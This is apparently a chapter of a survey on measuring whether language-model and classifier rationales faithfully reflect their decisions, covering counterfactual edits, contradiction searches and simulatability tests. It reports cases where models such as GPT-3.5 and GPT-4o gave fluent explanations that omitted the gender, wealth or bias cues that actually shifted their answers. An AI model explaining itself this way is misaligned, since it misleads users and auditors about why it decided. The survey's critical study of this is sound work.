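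Kumar and Talukdar also built a system in which the label could not depend on the rationale. A classifier chose a label from the premise and hypothesis, and the system then printed the rationale that the GPT-2 writer for that label had produced. Human raters judged an average of 81.4 of its first 100 rationales correct, compared with 82.4 for one version of NILE. Both systems used the same kind of writers and their rationales were about equally convincing, so a reader could not have told from the rationales that only NILE's could affect the label.

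### Rationales rated above the human ones

In *WT5?!*, Narang and colleagues used a much simpler design. They added the word "explain" to the start of the input and trained T5 to write the label, then "explanation:", then the reason. For a film review that complains about the acting, the target text was "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". This required no changes to the network or the loss.

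The larger of the two models, with 11 billion parameters, labelled 92.3% of e-SNLI items correctly. For each of 100 sampled items, five raters judged whether the explanation supported the label. A majority approved 90% of the model's explanations but only 78% of the human explanations in the dataset. On CoS-E the figures were 30% and 16%, partly because so many of the human explanations make no sense. For example, an annotator gave "health complications" as the explanation for the answer "printer" to a question about what one fills with ink to print.

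In another experiment, Narang and colleagues kept all the e-SNLI labels but only 100 of the explanations. Label accuracy stayed roughly constant. The model's explanations became less similar to the human ones, but were still more similar than those of the best earlier system. The stable label accuracy might mean that labelling and explaining are separate skills. But the model might also have already had usable reasons and needed only a few examples to learn how to report them.

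The model could also explain items from a dataset for which it had seen no explanations. It was trained on explanations from e-SNLI but only on labels from MNLI, a collection of premise and hypothesis pairs from a wider range of texts. Raters judged 82% of its MNLI explanations correct. None of these results concerns faithfulness, and Narang and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They concede that the model might make up its reasons, and they describe the approach as "only a surface-level improvement of interpretability".

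### Making a classifier contradict itself

In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) looked for a more visible failure, contradictory explanations. They tested the explain-first classifier with attention from the e-SNLI experiments, searching for pairs of inputs with the same premise for which its explanations would contradict each other.

Researchers searched for inputs that would make a classifier contradict an explanation it had already written. They first generated statements that contradicted the explanation, sometimes just by deleting the word "not". In other cases they moved the content into the template of a different label, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep". They had also trained a network to produce a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation. They gave this network the premise and a contradictory statement,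 then fed the resulting hypothesis to the classifier. The search succeeded if the classifier's new explanation exactly matched any of the contradictory statements.

One premise was "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair." For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the classifier predicted entailment and wrote "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction and wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside."

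The search started from the 9,824 items in the test set and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of them and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic. That left an estimated 443 realistic pairs, a success rate of about 4.51%. They also tried three times to find contradictions by hand and failed, so an ordinary reader of the classifier's explanations might never have noticed the problem.

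A contradiction between two explanations doesn't prove that either is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues point out that a classifier might detect a dog in an image when it processes one question and miss the dog when it processes another. "There is a dog" and "There is no dog" would then both describe its decisions accurately. The snowboarding case may well be of this kind. The label network received only the sentence "Snowboarding is not done outside", so that sentence probably produced the wrong label, which would make it a faithful account of the last step even though it is absurd as a claim about snowboarding.

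WT5 produces its label before its explanation. Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, built a faster search for contradictory explanations that also swaps words for their opposites, using a database of common-sense facts. On the smaller WT5 model, it took 40 minutes and found contradictions for 12.88% of the e-SNLI test items, after adjusting for unnatural hypotheses. The older search took ten days and found contradictions for 2.19%. These percentages depend heavily on the search, so they are best read as minimum rates.

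In one pair of examples, WT5 labeled the hypothesis "A man is on a motorbike" as entailment and wrote "A dirt bike is a motorbike". It labeled "The man is riding a motorbike" as contradiction and wrote "A dirt bike is not a motorbike". The outputs alone don't show whether the model really handled the two hypotheses differently or reached the second label for some other reason and then wrote a sentence to fit.

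Jang and colleagues report that better-rated explanations don't necessarily contain fewer contradictions. On CoS-E, people rated WT5's explanations above those of the system by Rajani and colleagues (0.55 against 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the search for contradictions succeeded more often against WT5 (0.95% against 0.42%). On e-SNLI, the better-rated system did have fewer contradictions. NILE was rated above WT5, 0.80 against 0.76, and the search succeeded against it only 3.13% of the time. But the ratings were close, and in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021) a version of WT5 scored slightly above NILE on the same kind of scale, 85.3 against 84.3 out of 100. With so few systems, the safest conclusion is that ratings are a poor guide to consistency.

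### Can the label be recovered from the rationale?

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared pipelines with self-rationalising models, using the 220-million-parameter version of T5 for every part. They trained a label predictor on human rationales and tested it on rationales from different sources. For CoS-E, this predictor also received the answer choices, but not the question. For comparison, they trained one predictor on the input together with the human rationale and another on the input alone. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

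| What the label predictor receives | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and human rationale | 98.72 | 90.42 | 80.84 |
| Human rationale only | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Self-rationalising model's rationale only | 90.52 | 62.00 | 53.15 |
| Pipeline's rationale only | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |
| Input only | 90.95 | 69.16 | 61.75 |

On CoS-E v1.11, adding the input to the human rationale raises accuracy from 68.63% to 80.84%, so even a human-written rationale is not sufficient by itself. For example, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" was meant to accompany a question, and without the question the predictor has to match that sentence to one of the answer choices. On e-SNLI, where the instructions asked for self-contained explanations, adding the input raises accuracy by only about one point.

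Human rationales alone predict the answer better than the questions alone do, because so many of the rationales contain the answer, not because their reasoning is especially good. A model that has to work out the answer itself can't be expected to write rationales that predict it as well.

The self-rationalising model's rationales indicate the correct label better than the pipeline's, by about eight points on each version of CoS-E. Wiegreffe and colleagues take this as evidence that a rationale writer needs to learn from labels as well as from explanations. But the self-rationalising model writes its label first, so its rationale can repeat the label. It also chooses the correct answer more often than the pipeline does (55.61% against 45.45% on v1.11), so some of its advantage may come from explaining the correct answer more often rather than from writing better rationales.

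The same problem affects the score that Wiegreffe and colleagues use for the quality of rationales:

quality = accuracy(input and rationale) − accuracy(input only)

This resembles simulatability, except that accuracy is measured against the *correct* label, not the label the model chose. Suppose a model answers "tasty" to the hamburger question and writes "Hamburgers taste good." The rationale makes the model's answer easy to predict, so it would do well on simulatability, although leakage-adjusted versions of that measure discount rationales that give the label away. It does badly on the quality score because it draws the predictor towards a wrong answer.

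On CoS-E v1.11, human rationales score 19.09 for quality, the self-rationalising model's score −6.06 and the pipeline's score −12.77. The −6.06 is the change in the predictor's accuracy, from 61.75% to 55.69%, when it also receives the self-rationalising model's rationales. The lower accuracy is almost exactly the model's own label accuracy of 55.61%. The predictor probably adopts most answers that the rationales support, including wrong ones. If so, the negative score mainly reflects the model's labelling errors and is weak evidence about its explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that the score mixes the two. They chose correct labels as the target because their noise experiments often made the model's own output too garbled to predict.

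### Two tests of association

Those noise experiments helped test whether a self-rationalising model's label and rationale are connected inside the network. In the first test, *robustness equivalence*, Wiegreffe and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input words. They increased the variance of the noise from 0 to 35 in steps of 5 and recorded when the labels and the rationales broke down. If only one had broken down, they would have concluded that the two were not strongly associated.

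For the hamburger question, the model still answered "have fun" at a variance of 15 and gave a sensible reason. At 20 the answer was garbled, and the rationale had become "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across CoS-E v1.0 as a whole, label accuracy likewise dropped most sharply between 15 and 20, and the quality of the rationales was lowest at 20. Above 20 the quality score rose again, but only because the rationales had become so nonsensical that the predictor probably ignored them. Wiegreffe and colleagues reached similar conclusions for the other two datasets.

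The second test, *feature importance agreement*, uses attributions that measure how strongly a tiny change in a word's embedding would affect an output score:

a(i) = Σⱼ |∂s / ∂xᵢⱼ|

Here s is the network's score for an output token, and xᵢⱼ is the j-th number in the embedding of input word i. Wiegreffe and colleagues summed these values over the label's tokens to find which words mattered for the label, and over the rationale's tokens to find which mattered for the rationale.

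They then masked the 10, 20 or 30% of input words with the highest attributions, retrained the model on the masked text and compared it with a model retrained on text with random words masked. Retraining matters because a model that has never seen masked text might fail just because the text is unfamiliar. On all three datasets, masking the words that mattered for the rationale lowered label accuracy, and masking the words that mattered for the label damaged the rationales, in both cases more than random masking did.

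A faithful model should pass these tests. If noise changes the label but the rationale still supports the old one, the rationale can't describe the new decision. If the rationale depends on words that don't affect the label, it probably describes something other than the decision.

But an unfaithful model can also pass these tests, and the "sleeping" classifier probably would. Its label and rationale depend on the same embeddings, so enough noise will ruin both. At high noise levels, T5 stopped writing the marker that separates the label from the rationale, and the researchers counted the label as wrong. Part of the collapse they measured was therefore a general failure to produce output in the right format.

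Feature importance agreement is also an easy test to pass, because it compares the important words with random ones, many of which, like "a" and "is", hardly matter for labels or rationales. A classifier and a separate explainer trained on the same items would both rely on words such as "running" and "sleeping", and would probably pass without sharing any computation. The tests do make it less likely that the model uses entirely different parts of the input to label and to explain.

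### What a guarantee costs

A pipeline predicts the label from the rationale, which should link the two more strongly than association alone. In these experiments, the resulting loss of accuracy varied greatly with the task. Compared with a T5 that only predicts labels, the pipeline of Wiegreffe and colleagues lost 1.8 points on e-SNLI, 15.7 on CoS-E v1.0 and 16.3 on v1.11. Some of this loss comes from writing rationales at all, because the self-rationalising model also lost 0.1, 4.3 and 6.1 points. The pipeline, which has twice as many parameters as the self-rationalising model, scored 1.7, 11.4 and 10.2 points below it.

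These accuracy losses arise partly because rationales leave out information that the question supplied, and partly because a small T5 wrote poor rationales. A stronger model would reduce the second part of the loss, and might reduce the first if it learned to include the missing information. The experiments therefore don't show how much accuracy a pipeline built from current models would lose.

The loss of accuracy also brings only a limited benefit, since the label may depend on the rationale's template instead of its claim. NILE loses less accuracy. Its processor receives the premise and hypothesis as well as the rationales, and its test accuracy was only 0.6 to 0.8 points below that of the classifier without rationales. But the processor can ignore what the rationales claim, so we have to test whether it uses them, as Kumar and Talukdar did by shuffling the rationales.

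In all these comparisons, the measured loss is in label accuracy, and none of the studies scored fluency separately from the quality of the explanation. NILE's rationales were as convincing as those from the version in which rationales had no effect on the label, so making the label depend on them did not require worse explanations. Requiring rationales to be sufficient could still make them less fluent, because a rationale that replaces the whole input must repeat whatever the label predictor needs, while people usually leave out what their reader already knows. For example, the clumsy sentence about child and daughter is nearly enough to identify the label, while the hamburger sentence reads more naturally but depends more on a question that the predictor never receives.

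## Tests that change the input and read the rationale

Kumar and Talukdar could test NILE by shuffling its rationales because NILE used them to choose the label. That test can't be used on a model such as WT5, which writes its rationale after the label, but editing the input works on any classifier.

Shuffling and editing test different properties. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *causal faithfulness*, where the label depends on the rationale, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where the rationale reflects how the model decided. Causal faithfulness is possible only if the model writes the rationale before the label, while explanatory faithfulness is possible in either order. Input edits test explanatory faithfulness.

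### Inserting a word

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known test of this kind, the *counterfactual test*. The researcher inserts a word into the input and runs the classifier again. If the label changes, the researcher checks whether the new rationale mentions the inserted word. The two inputs differ only in that word, so if the classifier always gives the same input the same label, the word caused the change and the new rationale should mention it.

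One e-SNLI premise describes a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The classifier predicted neutral and wrote "Not all men are tall." With "blue" added before "suit", it predicted contradiction and wrote "A man is not a tall person." The second rationale fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue". It is also implausible, since the obvious reason for a contradiction is that a black suit isn't blue.

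Atanasova and colleagues tested four classifiers built from T5-base on e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence violates common sense. The classifiers differed in whether one model or two produced the label and the rationale, and in whether the model generating the rationale received a label to justify. The inserted words came from two sources. One was a T5 model trained to fill gaps in a text to suit a given label, so it could suggest words likely to push the classifier towards a different label. The other was a dictionary, from which they drew adjectives and adverbs at random. Each source supplied four candidates at each of four positions.

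The table combines both sources and gives the range across the four classifiers, in percent.

| Dataset | Items where an insertion changed the label | Of those, items where the rationale omitted the insertion | Failures among all test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67 | 49–58 | 31–37 |
| CoS-E | 57–67 | 82–88 | 49–59 |
| ComVE | 58–63 | 74–84 | 43–52 |

One failed insertion is enough to count an item as a failure, so trying more positions or candidates could raise these rates, as Atanasova and colleagues note. They warn against reading the figures as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. The comparison between classifiers is more informative. Camburu and colleagues had hoped that explaining first with separate models would produce more faithful rationales, but none of the four designs was consistently better.

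Their other test, *input reconstruction*, turns the rationale into a new input. If the stated reason is sufficient, the classifier should give the new input the same label as the original. Many e-SNLI rationales follow templates, which they used to extract the new inputs. One classifier labelled an item neutral and wrote "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When they used "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis, the classifier labelled the pair entailment.

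This test resembles the sufficiency test for highlights, but it works only when the rationale fits a template. Atanasova and colleagues could rebuild 39 to 45% of the e-SNLI items, and the classifier's label changed on about a fifth of those. They found no way to rebuild CoS-E items. On ComVE they replaced the sensible sentence with the rationale, and 23 to 40% of items failed. In one case, the classifier had picked "Monkeys have long necks" as the sentence that violates common sense, with the rationale "Monkeys have short necks." When given those two sentences as a pair, it picked "Monkeys have short necks" as the violation.

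A failed reconstruction is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it looks, because the rebuilt input is shorter and stranger than the original, and the rationale may rely on context that its writer didn't need to repeat. For example, the sentence about talking omits a detail in the original hypothesis, that the people are about to go into work.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) tested prompted models that explain before answering. The researchers took ambiguous questions about two people from a test for social bias and added weak evidence, such as what each person was doing or saying. According to *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), the models could use this evidence to justify biased choices without mentioning the bias. The models from 2023 are long out of date, but most later tests also change something that affects the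 answer and check whether the explanation mentions it.

### Why counting mentions rewards long rationales

A classifier can always pass the counterfactual test by copying its whole input into its rationale, because the rationale then mentions every inserted word. Such a rationale doesn't show the reader which words mattered. Siegel and colleagues therefore argue that a faithful rationale must mention influential words more often than words that have little effect.

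An invented example shows the difference. A researcher makes 200 edits, of which 50 change the label.

| | Rationale mentions the word | Rationale omits the word |
|---|---|---|
| Edit changes the label | 30 | 20 |
| Edit leaves the label unchanged | 30 | 120 |

The counterfactual test uses only the upper row. The rationales mention 30 of the 50 influential words, a mention rate of 60%. The lower row shows that they also mention 30 of the 150 harmless words, or 20%. The *phi coefficient*, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, uses all four counts:

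φ = (30 × 120 − 20 × 30) / √(50 × 150 × 60 × 140) = 3,000 / 7,937 ≈ 0.38

A phi of 1 means that the rationales mention exactly the influential words, and a phi of 0 means that mentions are unrelated to influence. A classifier that repeats its entire input has a mention rate of 100%, but its phi is undefined (0 divided by 0), so it gets no credit. A classifier that mentions 48 of the 50 influential words and 144 of the 150 harmless ones has a mention rate of 96% and a phi of exactly 0.

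Siegel and colleagues first proposed a slightly more complicated version, the *correlational counterfactual test* (CCT). Instead of recording only whether the label changed, it measures how far the label probabilities moved:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of label y before and after the edit, and the sum runs over all labels. The CCT is the correlation between this distance and whether the rationale mentions the word. It can register an edit that raises a label's probability from 1% to 49%. The original test does not count that edit because the top label stays the same, though it would count a move from 49% to 51%.

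In one e-SNLI item, four horses pull a carriage, and the hypothesis is that they are scrawny. When the input was changed to describe the horses as "joyous", the largest Llama 2 model's prediction shifted sharply, by a distance of 0.7, and the model wrote "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." The logic is poor, but the explanation counts in the model's favour because it mentions the word that shifted the prediction.

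The dataset on which a model does best can differ between the two ways of scoring. Siegel and colleagues prompted Llama 2 models with 20 human explanations from e-SNLI, ComVE or ECQA. ECQA is a dataset of multiple-choice questions with longer explanations than CoS-E's. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model when it predicted before explaining.

| Dataset | Influential words omitted | CCT |
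|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA scores best on omissions and worst on correlation. This is because the model imitated ECQA's wordy explanations, which repeat much of the question, and so mentioned most inserted words whether or not they affected its answer. Having the model explain before answering helped only on ComVE, where it raised the CCT from 0.172 to 0.238. It lowered the CCT from 0.411 to 0.304 on e-SNLI and from 0.083 to 0.038 on ECQA.

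### Short rationales and large models

The CCT needs label probabilities, which the developers of commercial models often don't provide. In a much larger study, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) replaced the CCT with the phi coefficient from the example above, which they called the *phi-CCT*. The phi-CCT explained 92% of the variation in the CCT across their experiments, compared with 9% for the original mention rate.

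Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 edits per dataset. A language model rated the edited sentences for naturalness, and they kept only the top 5%, because many random insertions had produced very odd text. Some models had only learned to predict text, and imitated human explanations in the prompt. The others were *instruction-tuned*, or trained to follow requests, so the researchers could ask them for rationales of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive".

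Concise rationales from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored higher than comprehensive ones on both the CCT and the phi-CCT, but this does not show that short rationales are more faithful. Inserting a random word rarely changes the label, and on ComVE only 1.4% of insertions changed this model's answer. The correlation therefore mostly reflects how well a rationale avoids mentioning words that had no effect on the answer.

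The next table extends the invented example to show this. It compares the earlier rationales with a terser set and with the near-copies of the input, and gives phi when a quarter of the edits are influential, as above, and when only 1% are.

| Rationales | Influential words mentioned | Harmless words mentioned | Phi, 25% influential | Phi, 1% influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 60% | 20% | 0.38 | 0.10 |
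| Terser | 30% | 4% | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Near-copies of the input | 96% | 96% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Although the rationales in each row stay the same, phi falls by about two thirds or more in the first two rows when influential edits become rare, and the terser set overtakes the fuller one. So a phi-CCT of 0.10 may reflect the choice of edits as much as the quality of the rationales. Scores from datasets with different shares of influential edits aren't comparable, which affects some of the differences between the ComVE and e-SNLI scores above.

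Siegel and colleagues address this problem with a score called *F-AUROC*. They ask the same model for rationales at five lengths and plot, for each length, the share of influential words mentioned against the share of harmless words mentioned. The score is the area under the outer edge of these points. It is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 if they match it perfectly, and it doesn't depend on how rare influential edits are. A model that could write both the fuller and the terser rationales in the table would score about 0.72. The score rewards a model that can vary the amount of detail while still distinguishing influential words from harmless ones.

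By every measure in the study, faithfulness rose with task accuracy and, within each model family, with model size. Instruction tuning made less difference. After accounting for explanation length, the study found that instruction-tuned models and models imitating human explanations often lay on roughly the same curve. Instruction-tuned models presumably write more polished prose than models that imitate crowd workers, so we might have expected them to be less faithful if polish reduces faithfulness. But the study did not score fluency, and length is a poor substitute for it.

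Siegel and colleagues point out an important limit to this encouraging trend. Their tasks call for common sense and often have one natural way to solve them. A competent model will tend to have good reasons, and a model trained to write plausible rationales will tend to write down those same reasons. The rationales would then be faithful even if the model were not reporting its actual computation. Siegel and colleagues suggest testing tasks with several plausible routes to an answer, to see whether models report the route they took.

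A good model can fail these tests even on common-sense tasks. One premise in the e-SNLI tests describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the older man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave neutral a probability of 99.8% and explained that he might be sweeping inside. When "greyish" was inserted before "building", the model gave entailment a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Entailment is the correct label and the new rationale is fluent and sensible, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that the colour of the building had affected the answer.

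Checking whether a rationale contains a word misses synonyms and gives credit to a rationale that calls the word irrelevant. The edits are also limited to single adjectives and adverbs, so a model could raise its score by mentioning only adjectives and adverbs, which is a concern when training models on these measures.

### Changing a whole concept

People and language models usually give reasons such as someone's age or a patient's symptoms, rather than a single adjective. Matton and colleagues therefore edit *concepts*, pieces of information that may take several words to express.

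Matton and colleagues give the example of two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. GPT-3.5 preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the applicants' genders but kept their ages, skills and personalities the same, the model preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of trials. One explanation for the original choice cited the younger applicant's problem-solving skills, and one for the later choice cited the older applicant's experience. Both are reasonable things to say about a nurse, but none of the explanations mentioned gender.

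The faithfulness score is based on two numbers for each concept in a question. The *causal effect* measures how far the model's answers shift when GPT-4o edits the question to change or remove the concept. The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as a reason. The score is the correlation between the two across concepts, so it is high when the explanations tend to mention the concepts that shift the answers.

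Matton and colleagues applied this to 30 of the bias questions that Turpin and colleagues had adapted. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the question is which man is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined. Its explanations cited the ambiguity of what the men were doing and never mentioned their wealth. But when the editor removed the information about wealth, the model often chose the man who had asked for help.

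| Concept | Causal effect on GPT-4o | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| The men's tasks | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| The men's wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

The plain correlation between these two columns is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model combines evidence from all the questions instead of relying on three concepts. They suspect safety training taught the language model to avoid choosing between people when a question mentions social identity. If so, the behaviour was probably intended, but the explanation still omitted the reason for it. GPT-3.5 scored higher overall, but its explanations more often omitted the influence of social bias, which may be the more harmful omission.

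Across the bias questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. One of the medical questions described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and insisted that she was fat. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but its explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect.

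The oldest model scored best on both datasets, but this is weak evidence against Siegel and colleagues' finding that better models are more faithful. With 30 questions per dataset, the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. On the bias questions they run from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. The tasks also differ, because Turpin and colleagues designed the bias questions to elicit answers whose real reasons would look bad if stated, while on Siegel and colleagues' questions the real reason is usually a respectable one. Better models may be more faithful only when the real reason is respectable. All three models are now well behind the best available, so the results are more useful for deciding where to look for unfaithfulness than for estimating how common it is today.

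### Supplying what the model found missing

A rationale sometimes contains a prediction that researchers can test. If a model rejects an option because a fact is missing, adding that fact should make the model more likely to choose it. In September 2026, Rastogi tested this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* The candidates were possible answers to a question, mostly films and people, each with a short profile.

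One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. In its rationale, the reason given for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall*, another of the six options, was that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence stating that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. An irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same place didn't change the choice. The added information was false, but that doesn't matter here because the rationale's only objection was that the profile lacked it.

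The overall results are less clear. In one run with three open models and about 380 questions, 25 choices switched to the rejected option only when Rastogi added the missing fact, and 7 switched only when he added the irrelevant sentence. This difference was still significant after a correction for the number of comparisons in the study, but the two sentences had the same effect on more than nine in ten questions. With six options instead of four, the counts were 32 and 15, and the difference was no longer significant after the correction. With three other models, the counts were 10 and 6, which are too small to support a conclusion.

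The strongest result was unrelated to the stated reason. In the six-option run, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected option than to an option the model hadn't mentioned, by 36 cases to 9. The rejected option is usually the runner-up, so almost any change to it may change the choice. Comparing two sentences added in the same place avoids that problem, but the two sentences also differed in how naturally they read. Among the third of items where they were closest in naturalness, the effect of the missing fact was weaker and no longer statistically significant. The fluency at issue here is that of the inserted text, not the rationale, but it can still easily confound a test of faithfulness.

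Reading the profiles shows that about 32% of the specific complaints were about a fact that the profile did contain. Rastogi's first program for extracting the model's choice mistook a rejected option for the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses he could check. That error would have led the study to report six significant effects instead of four. Most of the tests in this section use similar programs, or another language model, to read the answers.

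### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

All these experiments compare a model's outputs with one another. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that many so-called faithfulness tests measure *self-consistency*, which is whether a model's labels and explanations fit together. A model can be consistent without describing its computation correctly.

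A separate explainer with no access to the classifier illustrates this objection. Given the edited sentence about joyous horses and the label "contradiction", it writes that joyous horses are not scrawny. It passes the test by guessing which word a sensible reader would think caused the label. Passing many such trials would still be some evidence of faithfulness, because the guesses would have to match the classifier's behaviour. But they could match simply because the classifier usually relies on the words a sensible reader would choose.

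Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, a measure that uses attributions to estimate how much each input word contributed to the label and how much it contributed to the rationale, then compares the two patterns. It doesn't depend on finding a particular word in the rationale, so it is useful when a rationale paraphrases the input. CC-SHAP offers finer evidence about self-consistency, but it resembles the feature importance agreement test of Wiegreffe and colleagues, and the "sleeping" classifier could pass it in the same way.

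One reply is that self-consistency is the best evidence available. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, measure faithfulness with self-consistency checks because nobody has direct access to the true explanation and many models can only be reached through an interface that returns text. Their results varied with the kind of explanation, the model and the task, and they concluded that people shouldn't trust self-explanations in general.

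Parcalabescu and Frank had stressed the importance of using the model's probabilities, as both CC-SHAP and the CCT do, and not only its final text. Siegel and colleagues respond that the phi-CCT ignores the probabilities and gives nearly the same results as the CCT. So using probabilities doesn't seem to make this particular test measure anything deeper than consistency.

We think the objection is right about models that pass these tests, because a model's labels and rationales can fit together even if the rationales describe a process that never took place. But we think it is mostly wrong about models that fail, since at least one rationale must have left something out if the labels and rationales don't fit together. To learn how well a high score indicates faithfulness, researchers need models whose real reasons they already know from evidence inside the model or from its training.

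### When the same input gives different answers

In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests don't suit language models at all, partly because a model's answer and explanation can both vary between runs of the same prompt. If a researcher inserts a word and the label changes, the change may be due to chance.

If a model changed its label on 5% of unedited reruns, about 10 of the 200 edits in the invented example might show a new label for reasons unrelated to the inserted word. A faithful rationale would omit the word in those cases, but the test would count each omission as a failure. Up to half of the 20 omissions could therefore be false alarms.

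However, researchers can measure this variation, and some of the studies above controlled it. Siegel and colleagues had their models pick the most probable next word every time, which removes most of the randomness. Matton and colleagues drew 50 responses to each question and compared the distributions of answers. Rastogi also used the most probable words and asked every question again without an edit, and none of the 1,264 repeated answers changed. Herrewijnen and colleagues ask for tests that account for variation, so researchers can still edit inputs under their argument if they don't draw conclusions from single random runs.

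Their next objection is harder to answer. Models can react to a comma or a change in spacing, so an edit may change the label because the prompt looks different and not because of what the new word means. Detecting this requires irrelevant edits of the same size, since repeating the same run won't reveal it. Rastogi's results suggest that such edits can change a choice quite often when they are made in the wrong place. The counterfactual test has no such control, so "greyish" may have changed Qwen's label by altering the prompt and not by describing the building. The rationale would still have failed to mention what changed the label, but "the building was greyish" wouldn't have explained the change well either.

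Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, so deleting the supposed evidence changes nothing. They acknowledge that this can show that an explanation is unfaithful, if the explanation attributed the answer to the deleted words. But the answer may also stay the same because the input contains a second good reason for it, as in the review where "great" appears twice, and then the explanation could still be accurate.

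They conclude that self-explanations are highly plausible and questionably faithful but could still be very useful, for example as arguments that a doctor weighs before making a diagnosis. They add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. A doctor can weigh an argument even if it doesn't describe the model's computation, but an auditor who wants to find out why a model rejected someone needs an explanation that does.

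### What a failed test proves

Suppose an edit reliably changes the label, and irrelevant edits of the same kind don't. If the new rationale doesn't mention the edit in any form, it has omitted something that made the difference between the two labels. Someone who relied on the rationale wouldn't have known that undoing the edit would restore the old label. This is true however well the rationale reads, and whether we call the test one of faithfulness or of self-consistency.

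The failure doesn't prove that the rationale's reasons are false. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an inserted word might make a classifier rely on other parts of the input, in which case a rationale that cites those parts would be accurate but incomplete. They assume that such cases are rare and leave the question to later work. The failure also doesn't show that the rationale for the *original* input was unfaithful, since the test examines the one written after the edit. The evidence is stronger in the nursing example, because Matton and colleagues found the same omission before and after the swap, across 100 trials of each question. The skills and age cited in the explanations may have played a part, but the explanations never mentioned gender, and changing gender alone reversed the model's preference.

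## Tests of whether a rationale helps predict the classifier

A reader of GPT-3.5's explanations in the nursing example would have wrongly expected the model to keep its choice when the applicants swapped genders. Simulatability tests measure how much a rationale improves such predictions by an observer, called the *simulator*. Unlike the single-word edit tests, they don't search the rationale for a particular word, so a paraphrase counts if it helps the simulator.

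### When the rationale gives the label away

In the simplest version, the simulator predicts the label of the same item that the rationale explains. A rationale can then score well just by stating the label, which researchers call *label leakage*. The sentence about hamburgers and a good time comes close to stating the label, since it points to "have fun" even without the question.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that human explanations leak the label about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI. They don't consider leakage a fault, since a good reason for a label usually points to that label. But when a rationale makes predictions of the classifier more accurate, the gain may come from the leaked label rather than the reasoning.

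Their remedy is to score leaking and non-leaking items separately. The simulator is a T5 model trained to predict the classifier's outputs. During training it sometimes receives only the input or only the rationale, so it learns to work with either. If it can predict the label from the rationale alone, the item goes into the leaking group. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) is the average of the two groups' gains:

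LAS = ½ (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items)

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 rationales leak. On those items, the rationale raises the simulator's accuracy from 80% to 98%, a gain of 18 points. On the other 100, it lowers accuracy from 70% to 60%. The average gain over all 1,000 items is 15.2 points, but LAS is (18 − 10) / 2 = 4.

Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those of four T5 systems. Two used a single model for both labels and explanations, and two used separate models. The scores for human explanations measure how well they help to predict the human label.

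| Source of the explanations | Simulator accuracy, e-SNLI | LAS, e-SNLI | LAS, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.36% | 4.31 | 14.73 |
| One model, explaining its chosen label | 99.97% | 4.34 | −1.31 |
| One model, explaining without a label | 93.72% | −15.83 | −7.07 |
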